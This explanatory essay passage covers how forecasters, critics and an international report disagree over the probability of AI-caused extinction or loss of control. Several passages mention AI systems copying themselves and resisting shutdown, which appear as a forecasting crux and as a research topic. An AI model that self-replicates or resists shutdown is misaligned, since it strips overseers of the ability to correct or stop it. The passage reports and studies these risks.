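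Such small movements may be normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had run joint studies with their intellectual opponents. Asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also found that the groups' disagreement was not mainly about the next few years. They tested this by looking for cruxes, which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-run risk.

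They illustrate a fairly strong crux with a person who puts the risk at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of some event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate rises to 29.7%, because her possible future estimates should average out to her present one:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

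The groups differed much more about the long run, even though the median participant in each thought there was roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in nearly every economically relevant field. Asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

The sceptics and the concerned group also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. But their estimates for the next thousand years were close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several severe outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

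Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to assumptions that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned participants also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

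Many people in both groups said that forecasts this far ahead were very uncertain, but acknowledging this evidently did not make their estimates agree.

Some sceptics still thought the risk was serious. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Such people could agree that the risk is not negligible, even though their estimates are far below ESPAI's median. The consensus on that claim may therefore be wider than it appears from counting answers above 1%.

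The study can't show how many AI researchers hold either view, because the organisers chose participants for their disagreement.

### Probabilities without a model or a track record

Narayanan and Kapoor object that such probabilities should not guide governments at all, even if forecasters agreed on them. They describe three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and argue that none of them works for extinction from AI:

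- **Past cases.** An insurer can look at thousands of earlier accidents. Nothing that has happened before is similar enough to the creation of superintelligent AI.
- **A theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by counting small impacts and working out how frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.
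- **A track record.** People may trust a forecaster who has often been right. But a good record on elections says little about extinction, and it can't reveal whether someone overestimates very rare events.

They support the last point with a calculation about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. Their forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point, so luck easily hides the difference in their scores.

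If the lowest forecast the second person will give is ε, telling the two people apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, a common way of grading forecasts. With ε = 0.01, that is 100 million forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it is 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. So no superforecaster's record could show whether an estimate of 0.38% should be 0.0038%.

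Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI researchers to overestimate the risk, because people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to work on it. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' guesses, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that most respondents share. They prefer the wording of the extinction statement, which they call "admirably blunt", although they strongly disagree with the statement's substance.

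The main reply is that governments have to act on some estimate. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the debate study, argues this in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says that decision-makers already rely on forecasts, usually unstated ones, and that people who hold hearings on AI assume the risk is big enough to matter. Published numbers at least let people say how far they disagree and why.

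Hickman (2024), who also co-wrote the debate study, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events are useful and can inform policy. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two of them can't know that restricting AI development is likely to increase it, as they claim.

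Karger is right that a government that does nothing is also acting on an estimate that the risk is low. So governments need a rough idea of the risk, but it doesn't follow that they can rely on the difference between 1% and 5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor take this into account by recommending policies that would help across a range of estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. The dispute matters most for measures with serious drawbacks, such as limits on AI development, which might be easy to justify if the risk is 10% and very hard to justify if it is 0.01%.

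### How an international report words the disagreement

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had to describe this disagreement to governments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The section closest to the extinction statement is about loss of control. They define this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

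Bengio and colleagues write that "experts disagree about the likelihood and potential severity" of this. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others think they are implausible because AI will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues give no probability of their own and don't say how many experts hold each view.

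They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it. The debaters in 2023 had overlapping disagreements about AI's abilities, its goals and society's response.

The cautious wording suits a group whose members would probably never agree on a number. Bengio, who chaired the work, signed the extinction statement. Kapoor was one of the writers, and the senior advisers included Narayanan, Geoffrey Hinton and Thomas Dietterich, who has criticized ESPAI. According to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any one contributor.

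Bengio and colleagues don't treat the disagreement as a reason to wait. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judge that current systems lack the abilities to cause a loss of control, but they write that managing the risk could require "substantial advance preparation despite existing uncertainties".

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, cites more recent research on AI systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown, the abilities the debaters had picked for one of their best cruxes. It treats the results as evidence about particular abilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. The consensus is about what to study, and one of the priorities is estimating the risk of losing control.
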